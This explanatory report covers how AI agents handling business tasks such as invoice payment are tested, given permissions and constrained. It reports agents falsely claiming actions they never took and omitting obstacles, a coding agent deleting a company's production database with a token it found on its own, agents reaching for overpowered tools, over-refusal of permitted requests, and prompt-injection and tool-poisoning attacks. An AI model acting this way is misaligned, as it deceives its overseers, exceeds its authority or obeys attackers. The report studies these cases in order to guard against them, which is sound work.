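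An exact comparison works only if each task has a single right outcome, so the researchers ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, examined the tasks it nearly always failed, and rewrote unclear instructions. The comparison also catches unwanted changes. The checks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of business workflows, likewise reject missing, wrong and extra effects. An agent that paid for the chairs correctly but also changed the supplier's address would fail.

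Some work changes no records. Of the 300 tasks in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), 100 ask agents for finance, legal or procurement decisions, which the researchers grade against written policy. For the other 200, they compare the agents' actions with the expected ones and check the databases before and after each task.

### What a correct final state can hide

Suppose one agent pays the €11,400 after the manager approves it, and another pays first and gets the approval the next morning. The second agent broke the rule, but a test that checks the final database without comparing the times would pass both. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their test, where an agent can return an item without the customer confirmation that the policy requires and still pass.

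Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often agents pass a task but commit at least one violation, which they call a "corrupt success". They ran GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 on τ-bench. To find violations, they had a language model read the full transcripts and check whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy and the data correctly, did what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

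About 27% of GPT-5's passes involved violations, as did 78% of Mistral's passes on the airline tasks. Counting violations also changed the ranking. On the shop tasks, Mistral passed more often than Kimi (68% versus 61%), but Kimi passed without a violation in 27% of its attempts, compared with only 16% for Mistral.

GPT-5 judged the transcripts and may be lenient towards its own work. The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and agreed with GPT-5 on about 94% of them, but this check doesn't measure how many violations it missed. The scoring also gives all violations equal weight, whether an agent misquotes the payment terms in an email or pays without approval, so the 27% is not the share of passes that would do real harm.

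Checking each action separately can miss violations that depend on earlier steps. Emailing a report without approval is a violation, for example, but the email looks the same as an approved one. In *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a checker that looked at single actions flagged 9% of such violations, while an auditor that reconstructed the earlier steps flagged 96%. A good test therefore needs the history as well as the result. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which has 555 tasks in nine business areas, scores the outcome, the steps, the speed and cost, and compliance with policy. It was a response to earlier tests built on customer records, which mostly checked whether the agent gave the right answer.

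### How the scores have changed

Newer tests are closer to the conditions inside a large company. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) extends τ-bench to a bank's customer service, with 97 tasks and 698 internal documents. The agent starts with 14 tools and can use another 51 only after reading about them in the documents. An average task requires between 9 and 10 tool calls and information from about 19 documents. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but the agent has to cancel it instead because of the rules for that card and its recent transactions.

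*EnterpriseOps-Gym* has 512 tools and 164 database tables across eight business areas, including human resources and IT support. Like the banking test, it grades the final state of the database. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, reran it in July with newer models in its own harness.

| Test | Best score at first | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, shop | 61.2% (GPT-4o, June 2024) | 79% (GPT-5, March 2026) |
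| τ-bench, airline | 35.2% (GPT-4o, June 2024) | 60% (GPT-5, March 2026) |
| τ-Knowledge, banking | 25.5% (GPT-5.2, March 2026) | 51.3% (Qwen3.8 Max, current leaderboard) |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | 37.4% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 51% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

The later τ-bench scores come from Cao and colleagues. GPT-5 is a 2025 model, so current models probably do better. The latest banking score comes from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, where Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3 score within a point of Qwen. One task is worth about a point, so the order of the top three means little. The best banking score has doubled since March, but the leading agents still fail about half the tasks in both newer tests.

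Finding the right document or tool is only part of the difficulty. When Shi and colleagues put all the necessary documents in the prompt, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed only 39.7% of the banking tasks. In the original EnterpriseOps-Gym tests, giving models a plan written by a person raised their scores by 14 to 35 percentage points. Both results suggest that the models tested had trouble working out what the rules required and in what order to act.

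Finance work seems to be especially hard for agents. The automation company Zapier based AutomationBench's 657 tasks on real workflows and set them in 40 simulated business apps. When Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark in July 2026, the share of objectives that agents completed was about half as large in finance tasks as in support and operations tasks. An average across departments may therefore overstate how well agents would handle a company's invoices.

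Scores can also be wrong because of the test itself. Princeton University removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard in December 2025 because the examples in the agent's prompt included tasks from the test. Cao and colleagues found tasks that penalised legitimate solutions, and conversations where the simulated customer confirmed an action and hung up in the same message. The agent then had no chance to act, and sometimes passed by accident. Princeton now bases its main results on a cleaned set of tasks, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and scores reliability separately from accuracy.

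### The same task eight times

A success rate is an average, but a company that runs a process every day also needs to know how often the agent will get through a week or a month without a failure. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

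pass^k = *p*ᵏ

An agent with a constant success rate of 90% has a pass^8 of 0.9⁸, or 43%. If it does one job each working day, it has a 57% chance of failing at least once in the first eight days and an 11% chance of getting through a month of 21 working days without a failure.

Researchers estimate pass^k by running each task *n* times and counting the successes, *c*. The estimate for one task is the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only successes:

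C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With three successes in four attempts, there are six possible pairs of attempts, and three of them contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%.

GPT-4o and GPT-5 succeed almost every time on some tasks and rarely on others. GPT-4o passed 61.2% of the shop tasks, which would give a pass^8 of 2% if every task were equally hard, but its actual pass^8 was just under 25%. GPT-5 passed 79%, which would give a pass^4 of 39% on the same assumption, but its actual pass^4 was 58%. A company can therefore find out which kinds of invoice an agent handles dependably and send the rest to a clerk. It also has to count violations, because GPT-5's pass^4 on the shop tasks fell to 24% when Cao and colleagues accepted only passes without a violation.

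GPT-5 scored much higher on pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, reaching 92% for four attempts at the shop tasks. This is a sensible measure for writing code, where a programmer can test four versions and keep the one that works. It doesn't fit a task like paying the furniture buyer's invoice, because each attempt could send real money.

Pass^k measures repeated attempts at one task, but the furniture buyer has 200 different invoices a month. If the agent has a 99% chance of handling each invoice correctly, it will average two mistakes a month and have a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of making none. For a 90% chance of a month without mistakes, it would need a success rate of about 99.95% per invoice. A 99% rate may be good enough if an accountant finds the two wrong payments at the end of the month and the supplier corrects its next bill, but money paid to a fraudster probably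 can't be recovered.

### Where agents go wrong

Yao and colleagues classified 36 failures by GPT-4o on the shop tasks. In 55% of them, the agent used a **wrong argument** or gave the customer wrong information. It usually picked the right kind of tool but gave it the wrong input. For example, one customer wanted to exchange a lamp for a less bright one, preferably with a mains adapter, and the agent chose the wrong lamp from the stock list. A similar error for the furniture buyer would be calling the payment tool with €12,000.

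Another 25% were wrong decisions, where the agent called the wrong kind of tool or called it at the wrong time because it had misunderstood or missed a rule. For example, the shop's policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent has to collect all the items before making the exchange. GPT-4o exchanged one item straight away and then couldn't exchange the second.

The researchers removed the written policy to see how much it mattered. GPT-4o's score fell by 4.4 points on the shop tasks, where the rules are close to common sense, and by 22.4 points on the airline tasks, where baggage allowances depend on membership level and cabin class. An agent might therefore do well on invoices because paying only for delivered goods is common sense, but fail on a company's more unusual rules.

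In the remaining 19%, the agent **stopped too early**. For example, a customer asked for a wrong address to be corrected in all their orders, and the agent checked only one. Such failures became more common as tasks required more changes to the database.

Agents also sometimes attempt tasks they should refuse. EnterpriseOps-Gym includes tasks that can't be done, and the best of the original models refused only 53.9% of them. When models didn't refuse, they attempted the task, sometimes with harmful side effects. For the furniture buyer, an agent that can't find a matching order might pay against a similar one.

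The violations that Cao and colleagues found in successful runs show a different pattern for each model. These are the shares for the airline tasks:

| Kind of violation | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke the policy | 35.1% | 30.4% | 24.2% |
| Described the policy wrongly | 29.7% | 47.8% | 26.3% |
| Reported data wrongly | 5.4% | 17.4% | 28.4% |
| Claims about its actions didn't match them | 18.9% | 2.2% | 14.7% |
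| Ignored a wish or question | 10.8% | 2.2% | 6.3% |

The table shows the kinds of violations each model committed, but not how often it committed them. GPT-5 had the fewest corrupt successes of the three. A check that recalculates every refund would catch many of Mistral's errors but few of GPT-5's, so a company that replaces its model should look at the new model's failures before it relies on its old checks.

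### When the agent reports success falsely

GPT-5 repeatedly told customers it would carry out an action they had confirmed, then never called the tool to do it. This is worse than a visible failure because nobody knows there is anything to fix. If an agent wrongly reports that it has paid a supplier, the company may not find out until the supplier sends a reminder with a late fee.

Newer models take fewer harmful actions, but their reports on their own work haven't improved in the same way. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in simulated workplaces. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the next two models took even fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their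 work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, but a company that builds its own harness would have to write and test such instructions itself.

Suppose the delivery record won't open, but the agent pays the full €12,000 anyway and reports that it has checked the invoice. If all 40 chairs did arrive, the payment and the final database are correct, so a test that checks only the database would count this as a success. The accountant would have no reason to look at the invoice again, and the agent might do the same next month when a delivery is short.

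The harness records every tool call, so it can compare the agent's report with what the agent did. It can easily detect a claimed payment that never happened. An omission is harder to detect because the software has to determine which failed lookups mattered.

### What simulated companies leave out

Real business software often responds to one change by automatically making others. If the agent marks the chair invoice as disputed, a rule might hold every other order from that supplier. *World of Workflows* (2026) recreates this in a system built on ServiceNow, software that large companies use to manage internal requests. The system contains more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows that the agent can't see. In its tests, leading models struggled to predict the side effects of their actions and to keep track of the changes. Simpler tests, where each tool changes only what its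 description mentions, will tend to overestimate how well an agent would perform in such a system.

Written policies are also incomplete. An experienced accountant may know that this furniture supplier always delivers missing chairs within a week, and that a formal dispute would only annoy them. Cao and colleagues note that their method can't detect violations of unwritten norms like this one. The requirement for a single right outcome also excludes cases like the 38 chairs, where several responses would be reasonable.

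Most of these tests also keep the tools, policy and starting records the same from one attempt to the next. In practice, companies change their approval limits, suppliers change their invoice formats, and software providers change their APIs. Pass^k measures consistency under fixed conditions, so an agent with a perfect score could still fail on every invoice after an update.

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises a test. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI's safety report on the models, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, expects such evaluations to become more misleading over time. This worry is reasonable for tests of honesty and rule-following, but it matters less for tests of competence, since an agent that can't calculate VAT in a test won't be able to do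 it at work either.

Some of the things that tests leave out can make agents look less reliable than they are. Companies can give an agent the easier parts of a process, let it ask a colleague, and correct a payment before the bank sends it. A score of 51% on tasks that researchers designed to be hard doesn't mean that half of a company's ordinary invoices would go wrong.

### Evidence from working companies

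Results from live use would avoid many of these problems, but so far they are much harder to check. *STAGE* (2026) describes a system for business workflows that is in an internal pilot at a bank. The model makes the individual judgements, and ordinary code controls the order of the steps. Its makers compared success, reliability over repeated runs and cost on public tests and on the bank's own workflows. Testing on real workflows is an advantage, but the bank's are private, so outsiders can't repeat those tests, and the makers have an interest in good results. A pilot may also get easier cases and closer attention than everyday work.

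A buyer should be especially careful with correction rates, the share of an agent's work that staff had to fix. Suppose a vendor reports that staff corrected 6 of 200 invoices, or 3%. If the agent had passed 80 of the 200 to a clerk, it completed only 120, and the rate for its own work is 5%. Staff also miss mistakes, particularly after weeks in which the agent was nearly always right. A better method is to have accountants process a random sample of invoices without seeing the agent's answers, and then compare their answers with the agent's. This also shows how often the accountants are wrong, which is the standard the agent has to beat.

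Small samples can't prove that an error rate is very low. If the agent handles *n* invoices without a mistake, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After a perfect month of 200 invoices, the true rate could be 1.5%, or three wrong invoices a month. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the furniture buyer would need 3,000 invoices in a row without an error. That would take 15 months, and the company would probably have replaced the model by then.

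## Whose permissions does the agent use, and who can misuse them?

An agent that has paid 3,000 invoices correctly could still pay a fraudster who finds a way to give it instructions. The possible damage depends on the agent's delegated authority, which is the permission a person or system gives it to act on their behalf. A fraudster can't use an agent that can only read invoices to send money.

Security engineers have long followed the rule of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes the classic statement of the rule, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published in 1975. They also argued that programs should have no access by default. But coding agents usually start with access to whatever files, keys and networks their user can reach.

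A programmer can apply least privilege to an ordinary program by giving it access only to the systems it uses, but nobody can list those systems in advance for an agent that chooses its own steps. For most invoices, the furniture buyer's agent needs one order and one delivery record. For the delivery of 38 chairs, it may also need the supplier's emails, the haulage company's tracking system or the warehouse's record of returns. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) write in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that broad permissions give an agent access it doesn't need, while narrow ones lead to a stream of approval requests.

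### Three ways to give the agent access

The simplest method is a standing grant, in which the finance department gives the agent one set of permissions for everything it might need, including all orders, supplier records, emails and payments. This is close to common practice. *PRISM* (2026) reports that mainstream systems authorise an agent once per session and show it every tool the connected servers offer. The agent rarely lacks a permission it needs, but anyone who misleads it can use all of that access.

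In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a user connects a coding assistant to GitHub with a classic access token, a string of characters that software presents in place of a password. The assistant can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every code project the user can reach. To summarise the open issues in one project, it needs two read-only tools.

The second method derives the permissions from the task. Before the agent starts, software reads the request and grants access to one order, one delivery record and payments to one supplier. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested a version of this on tasks from a fictional company with 15 kinds of permission. Setting limits for each department reduced risk-weighted access by 27.9% compared with giving an agent all 15 permissions. When a small language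 model also predicted the permissions for each task, the reduction was 84.4%.

But some of the access it removed was necessary, and in 21% of the 100 test tasks the agent would have lacked at least one permission it needed. Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld a needed permission in only 11% of tasks, but it granted something unnecessary in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. No setting of either model met the standard that Noyan had set in advance for real use. A more basic problem for the invoice agent is that software that is given only the request can't predict that the agent will need the tracking system, because "please deal with this invoice" reads the same whether 40 chairs arrived or 38.

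With the third method, the agent starts with little access and requests more when it needs it. This method works best when the agent's steps are hard to predict, but someone has to answer the requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that people approve without reading. Still, a clerk who sees dozens of harmless requests a day will probably stop reading them carefully.

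Permissions granted this way can also outlast their purpose. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes this problem in coding agents. If the invoice agent keeps its access to the supplier's emails after it has settled the question about the chairs, a malicious instruction in the next invoice could get the agent to misuse that access. Such permissions should therefore expire when the agent finishes the step that required them.

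The furniture buyer would probably do best with a mixture of permissions. The agent could have standing permission to read orders and deliveries. For each invoice, ordinary software could add permission to pay the supplier named on the purchase order, up to the value of that order. The agent would have to request any other permission, and these requests should be rare enough for an accountant to read each one.

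### Which permissions are the smallest?

Many online services handle permissions with OAuth, a standard that lets people give software access to their accounts without sharing their passwords. The user approves a request, and the service issues a token with one or more scopes, which are named bundles of permissions such as `files:read`. A scope usually covers a type of action, not a particular amount or recipient, so a token with a `payments:write` scope might let the agent pay any supplier any amount.

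Least privilege assumes that one grant of permissions is smaller than the others. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, checked this against the tables in which Microsoft and Google list what each permission allows. One grant is smaller than another only if the larger grant allows everything the smaller one does, and often each allows operations that the other doesn't. No single grant was the smallest for 30% to 33% of the tasks that Xu generated for Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's business software, compared with 3.2% for Google.

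One of the Google tasks was to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, a data analysis service. Either of two scopes is enough for this. One allows 286 operations across 10 services, including changes to data, while the other allows 565 read-only operations across 27 services. The first suits a company that worries about leaks, and the second suits one that worries about damage. A vendor's risk rating may not help with such a choice. Microsoft gives the same risk level to two permissions that are each enough for one task, although one allows 355 operations and the other 11.

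Xu built the tasks from the tables instead of observing what agents do, so the share in real work could be quite different. The suggestion to show the alternatives to whoever approves the grant applies either way.

### When agents reach for more power

An agent with several approved tools still chooses which to use. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave 11 models 544 tasks, each with six tools. Any of the six could do the job, but three had more power than necessary. For example, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system, or bypass that system's checks by writing directly to the database. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error.

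Six of the models used an overpowered tool in more than 30% of the tasks while an ordinary one remained untried. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in less than 10%. Failures made overpowered tools a much more likely choice. GPT-5.2 picked one first only 5 times, but picked one 35 times after two ordinary tools had failed.

Warning labels help somewhat. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with eight models and added notes such as "administer, cost 9/10" to the tool descriptions. With Qwen3.5-397B, this cut the rate of premature use of powerful tools from 38.4% to 19.1%. Most of the improvement was only a delay, because the model tried each ordinary tool once and then used a powerful one. When the model was also told to prefer the least powerful tools and to retry failed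 ones, it completed 51.1% of the tasks without an overpowered tool, up from 18.8%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, almost never overreached, but it completed only 19.9% of the tasks in the basic test. When it didn't finish a task, it had usually stopped and reported the errors. The furniture buyer would want an agent to do that if the payment system were down, but would find it a nuisance every time an order lookup timed out.

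### The token that deleted a database

In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, deleted the company's live database. The founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that it was a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6. According to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when a login failed. Without asking, it chose to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, and it searched the code until it found a token in an unrelated file.

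Someone had created that token to add and remove web addresses, according to a summary of Crane's account on bubbles.town, but it also let its holder delete live data. Railway's API deleted the data without a confirmation step. This also erased the backups, which were on the same volume, and everything was gone within nine seconds.

The data was later recovered. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution about the details because some come from the agent's own explanation. Even if that explanation is wrong, a token that could only change web addresses would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent decided. PocketOS would also have been safer if the agent hadn't been able to read files containing keys for other jobs.

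### Acting as the user or as itself

An agent can use a person's authority or have its own identity. If the invoice agent logs in as the finance director, it can do everything the director can, and the bank's records will attribute its payments to the director. If it has its own identity, the company can give it fewer permissions, see which actions it took and switch it off without locking anyone out. Parkinson and colleagues note that industry guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity and permissions.

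A separate identity creates a different risk when several people use the same agent, because one of them may get it to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns code into a form computers can run, which had permission to write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. The folder also held billing records. A user without access to those records told the compiler to write its output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called the compiler a **confused deputy**, meaning a program that uses its own authority to carry out a request from someone who lacks that authority.

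Suppose the invoice agent can read salaries because it sometimes checks bills for temporary staff. A warehouse worker who isn't allowed to see them could ask the agent what a colleague earns. To prevent this, the harness should check the person who made the request as well as the agent:

allowed = *A* ∩ *U* ∩ *T*

*A* is what the agent may do, *U* is what the person who made the request may do, and *T* is what the task requires. The symbol ∩ means an action must be in all three sets. The agent may read salaries, but the warehouse worker may not, so the harness refuses the request.

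Permissions should also shrink each time one agent passes work to another. The finance director may pay any supplier, the invoice agent may pay one supplier up to €12,000, and a second agent that looks up the delivery needs to read only one record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that limits should cover the arguments of a call and the amount of data it returns, as well as the choice of tool. For example, an agent that can look up one delivery shouldn't receive the supplier's whole history.

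Current systems often can't give different agents different authority. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out that coding agents typically have a single policy for the whole task. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes a model in which a planning agent can delegate separate, limited authority to each specialist. If a specialist needs access that the planner doesn't have, the request should go to a person who can grant it, as with the tax agent's request for transport documents under A2A.

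Governments have done little so far to settle these questions. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. NIST used the paper to ask companies and government bodies how organisations should identify agents and control their access, as Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* explains. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of Galluzzo's (2026) talk *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The paper does not yet give companies rules to follow, but Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* says the aim is a practical guide based on a demonstration with commercially available technology.

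The company may also need a software vendor's consent. A valid token gives an agent technical access, but the vendor's terms may forbid what the agent does with that access. In May 2025, Slack changed its API terms to ban bulk exports of customers' data and the use of that data to train language models. The furniture buyer should read the terms of its purchasing and banking software before connecting an agent, because a vendor that objects can cut off access partway through a month's payments.

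### What changed in MCP in July 2026

MCP lets servers require authorisation but doesn't force them to. For servers that people reach over the internet, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth. With the purchasing system, it could work like this:

1. The client calls the server without a token. The server refuses and lists the scopes that the request needs.
2. The client sends the user to an authorisation server, which handles approvals and issues tokens. The user approves the scopes.
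3. The authorisation server issues a token for the purchasing system alone.
4. If a later call needs more access, the server returns an error that names the missing scopes, and the client requests a new token.

The purchasing system must reject tokens meant for other servers and must not pass the client's token to another service. Without these rules, a malicious server could collect a token from the invoice agent and present it to the bank.

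One of the July changes addresses a related trick. A client that uses many MCP servers may also use many authorisation servers, and an attacker who runs one of them could try to make the client send it a login code issued by a legitimate one. Clients now have to record which authorisation server they expect a reply from and reject a reply that names a different one. The check is incomplete because authorisation servers don't yet have to include their names. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients must also tie their own login details to the authorisation server that issued them, and may not use those details with another.

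The new version also clarifies what happens in step 4. The client should request its old scopes together with the new ones:

*S*new = *S*old ∪ *S*required

The rule is convenient for users and prevents the client from losing access it still needs, but it also makes the agent more likely to keep permissions it no longer needs. For example, an agent that requests one extra scope on Monday and another on Tuesday could end the week with far more access than any single invoice requires.

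Two other changes help companies keep control from outside the model. Each request now carries the tool's name in a separate header, so a company's gateway can block the payment tool without reading the rest of the message. Model Context Protocol describes an optional extension that lets a company decide centrally which MCP servers its employees can use, so employees don't have to approve each one themselves.

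*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes the July version as turning lessons from earlier confused deputy failures into firm requirements. These requirements protect tokens well, but a token can't show why the agent is making a call. If a fraudster persuades the agent to pay a false invoice, the bank will still receive a valid token.

### Harmless permissions that become harmful together

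An agent that can read private files, read emails from strangers and send messages can leak those files to a stranger. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta". The agent is fairly safe if it can't send anything out or has no secrets to reveal. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported case on GitHub in which an agent followed a malicious instruction in a public project and used only the permissions it already had to read its user's private projects and publish their contents.

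This was a **prompt injection**. The attack is possible because the model receives both the user's request and the contents of a document as text, and has to work out which text has authority. An invoice could contain an instruction to use a new bank account, perhaps in white letters that a person wouldn't notice.

Malicious instructions can also be hidden in a tool's description, which is called **tool poisoning**. Models read descriptions before choosing a tool, so a poisoned description can influence an agent even if it never calls that tool. Poisoning goes further than the flattering descriptions that providers write to win more calls, because the hidden text may contain instructions to misuse a different tool. A malicious server can also return false data, keep whatever the agent sends it, or change a description after the company has approved it.

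MCP lets servers label a tool as read-only or destructive, which can help an honest developer warn users. But the labels come from the server itself, so a malicious server can label a destructive tool as read-only. The company should rely on labels that its own staff have written or checked.

One defence is the Agents Rule of Two, which allows a session to have at most two of three properties: untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change things or send messages out. In their design for elastic least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues turn the rule into a price. An agent has a budget for extra permissions, and the price of each is multiplied by

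*s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*)

where *φ* is the share of the forbidden combination that the session would have. With one of the three properties the multiplier is 1.5, and with two it is 3. With all three it would be infinite, so the software refuses. A property stays with the session even after the agent gives up the permission, since the text it has read is still in the context window. The idea is sensible, but nobody has yet shown how well it works in practice.

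The rule is awkward for the furniture buyer because paying an invoice involves all three properties. The agent reads a document from an outsider, compares it with confidential records and sends money.

The company could divide the work between two sessions. The first would read the invoice, with no access to company records or payments, and return only an order number, an amount and a bank account number. The second would receive only those three fields. They leave little room for a hidden instruction, but a fraudster can still put a false account number on the invoice, so ordinary software should compare the number with the supplier's record. The second session would also not receive a genuine note from the supplier, such as an apology for the two missing chairs.

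Splitting the work between agents doesn't help if they can pass material to each other freely. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how the permissions of several company agents can combine. One agent might read supplier emails and save notes in a shared folder, and another might read the notes and make payments. Neither agent would look dangerous if someone reviewed its permissions alone.

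### Can models tell who has authority?

*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how well ten models decide whether to act on a request. It uses 135 pairs of scenarios set in a consulting company. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request and documents, but the agent should act in one and refuse in the other. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a list of client contacts. A verified colleague wrote the memo in one scenario, and an unverified outsider wrote it in the other. A model passes a pair only if it gets both scenarios right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

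The pairs covered three situations. In the confused deputy pairs, the person making the request either had permission for the action or didn't. In the second group, the document's author was either trusted or not. In the third, a trusted colleague wrote the document, but the session's permissions didn't always cover the requested action.

The researchers first gave the models no information about authors or permissions, as they had found in four open-source agent systems from the OpenClaw family, none of which pass a user's permissions to the model. The models carried out both halves of 55% of the pairs, including the half they should have refused. They passed 5.8% of the pairs, which could only have happened by chance because the two halves looked identical.

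| Information and checks | Pairs passed |
|---|---|
| No information about authors or permissions | 5.8% |
| Verified authors and a list of permissions | 49% |
| The same, plus software that blocks every forbidden action | 63% |

Information therefore helps a great deal, and an outside check in the harness helps further. But the check can only block bad calls, so even with perfect blocking, the models failed 37% of the requests they should have carried out. When they gave a reason, they most often said the material was sensitive, such as personnel data.

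Some of those refusals may be reasonable. Under the benchmark's rules, a verified colleague can give the agent a task through a document, but a cautious company might want the user to confirm it first. The test used models from spring 2026, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ran each scenario only once. Current models may do better, but a company shouldn't rely on the model for a decision that ordinary software can make.

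In the confused deputy problem, software can make that decision by looking up the user's permissions. Prompt injection is harder, because a list of permissions can't show whether a payment request came from the accountant or from a line in the invoice. Siu and colleagues note that software would have to track which text caused each call, as a system called CaMeL tries to do. Their perfect check was given the right answers in advance, so such tracking can only approach its results on documents from untrusted authors.

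For invoices, the furniture buyer can avoid much of this problem by checking the payment instead of the text that prompted it. The payment tool could pay only suppliers already in the accounts, use only the bank account on record, and send no more than the value of the goods delivered. A hidden instruction could still make the agent pay a real supplier too early, but it couldn't make the agent send money to a stranger. But honest suppliers who change banks would have to wait until an accountant phones a number the company already had and confirms the new account.

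## How can a company control a process whose steps are not fixed?

Permissions can give an agent access to both the approval tool and the payment tool, but they don't control which it uses first. A fixed workflow sets the order by prescribing every step, but it handles only the cases its designer foresaw. A company can instead set process constraints, which are rules that must hold in every run, such as "no payment before approval", and leave the other decisions to the agent. The agent can then email the supplier, ask the haulage company or wait for the missing chairs without anyone redrawing the workflow.

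A company can combine the two approaches. Dumas and colleagues classify processes by whether a person, a rule-based system or an agent decides the next step. Whichever one decides can hand individual tasks to the others, so the furniture buyer's fixed workflow could pass only the exceptions to the agent.

### Framed autonomy

Business process management is the discipline of designing, running and improving a company's processes. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the discipline would have to change once agents do much of the work. It is a manifesto by 18 researchers from universities and companies including IBM, SAP and Meta, so it contains proposals and open questions, not test results.

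The central idea in Calvanese and colleagues' work is **framed autonomy**, in which an agent chooses its own actions within a frame of rules and restrictions. A *normative* frame states what must or must not happen, while an *operational* frame states how to do the work. They give the example of an agent that rejects late student assignments. An operational frame would tell the agent to look up the student's name, save the details in a database and then send an email. A normative frame could just forbid it to delete a rejected assignment without informing the student, leaving the order of the other steps open.

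For the short delivery, an operational frame might be "email the supplier, wait five days, then pay for the chairs received". A normative frame would be "never pay for goods that have not arrived". The operational frame is easier to test, but it is wrong if the supplier has already promised the last two chairs for tomorrow.

Some rules apply to several agents together, so no single agent can check them from its own work. For example, the company may have a limit of €50,000 a month for furniture and five agents handling the invoices. The manifesto suggests turning such limits into local ones, for instance €10,000 per agent. This keeps total spending within the limit, but it would block the €11,400 payment even if the other four agents had spent nothing. A shared budget avoids this problem, provided each agent reserves the money before it pays. Otherwise two agents could read the same balance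 and both spend it.

Calvanese and colleagues also want agents to explain their actions, take instructions in conversation and change how they work. They separate adaptation, which affects one case, from evolution, which changes all later ones. Waiting an extra day for one reliable supplier is adaptation, but starting to wait for every supplier is evolution because it changes company policy. An agent can reasonably adapt within its frame, but a person should approve any change to the frame.

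### A rule about order

"No payment before approval" sounds clear, but it leaves open whether one approval covers two payments. De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*, write process rules in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. In that notation, the approval rule is

¬*pay* W *approve*

Here *pay* is true at a step where the company sends money, and *approve* is true at a step where the manager approves the invoice. The symbol ¬ means "not". W means "weak until", so the condition on its left must hold at every step until the condition on its right becomes true. It is "weak" because the right-hand condition may never become true, in which case the left-hand condition must hold forever.

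| Step | Allowed | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match the invoice | Match the invoice |
| 2 | Manager approves | Pay €11,400 |
| 3 | Pay €11,400 | Manager approves |

In the allowed sequence, the agent does not pay at step 1, and the approval at step 2 lifts the restriction. In the forbidden sequence, the agent pays at step 2, while payment is still forbidden (¬*pay*), and the approval at step 3 does not undo the violation. The final database can look the same in both cases.

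The weak form is correct here because the ordinary "until", written U, would require approval to come eventually, so every invoice the manager rejected would break the rule.

The formula still has a gap, because after one approval it permits any number of payments. A second formula closes it:

□(*pay* → ○(¬*pay* W *approve*))

The symbol □ means "always", → means "if … then", and ○ means "from the next step". After each payment, the agent needs a new approval before it can pay again. When the last two chairs arrive, the agent therefore has to ask for approval again before it sends the remaining €600.

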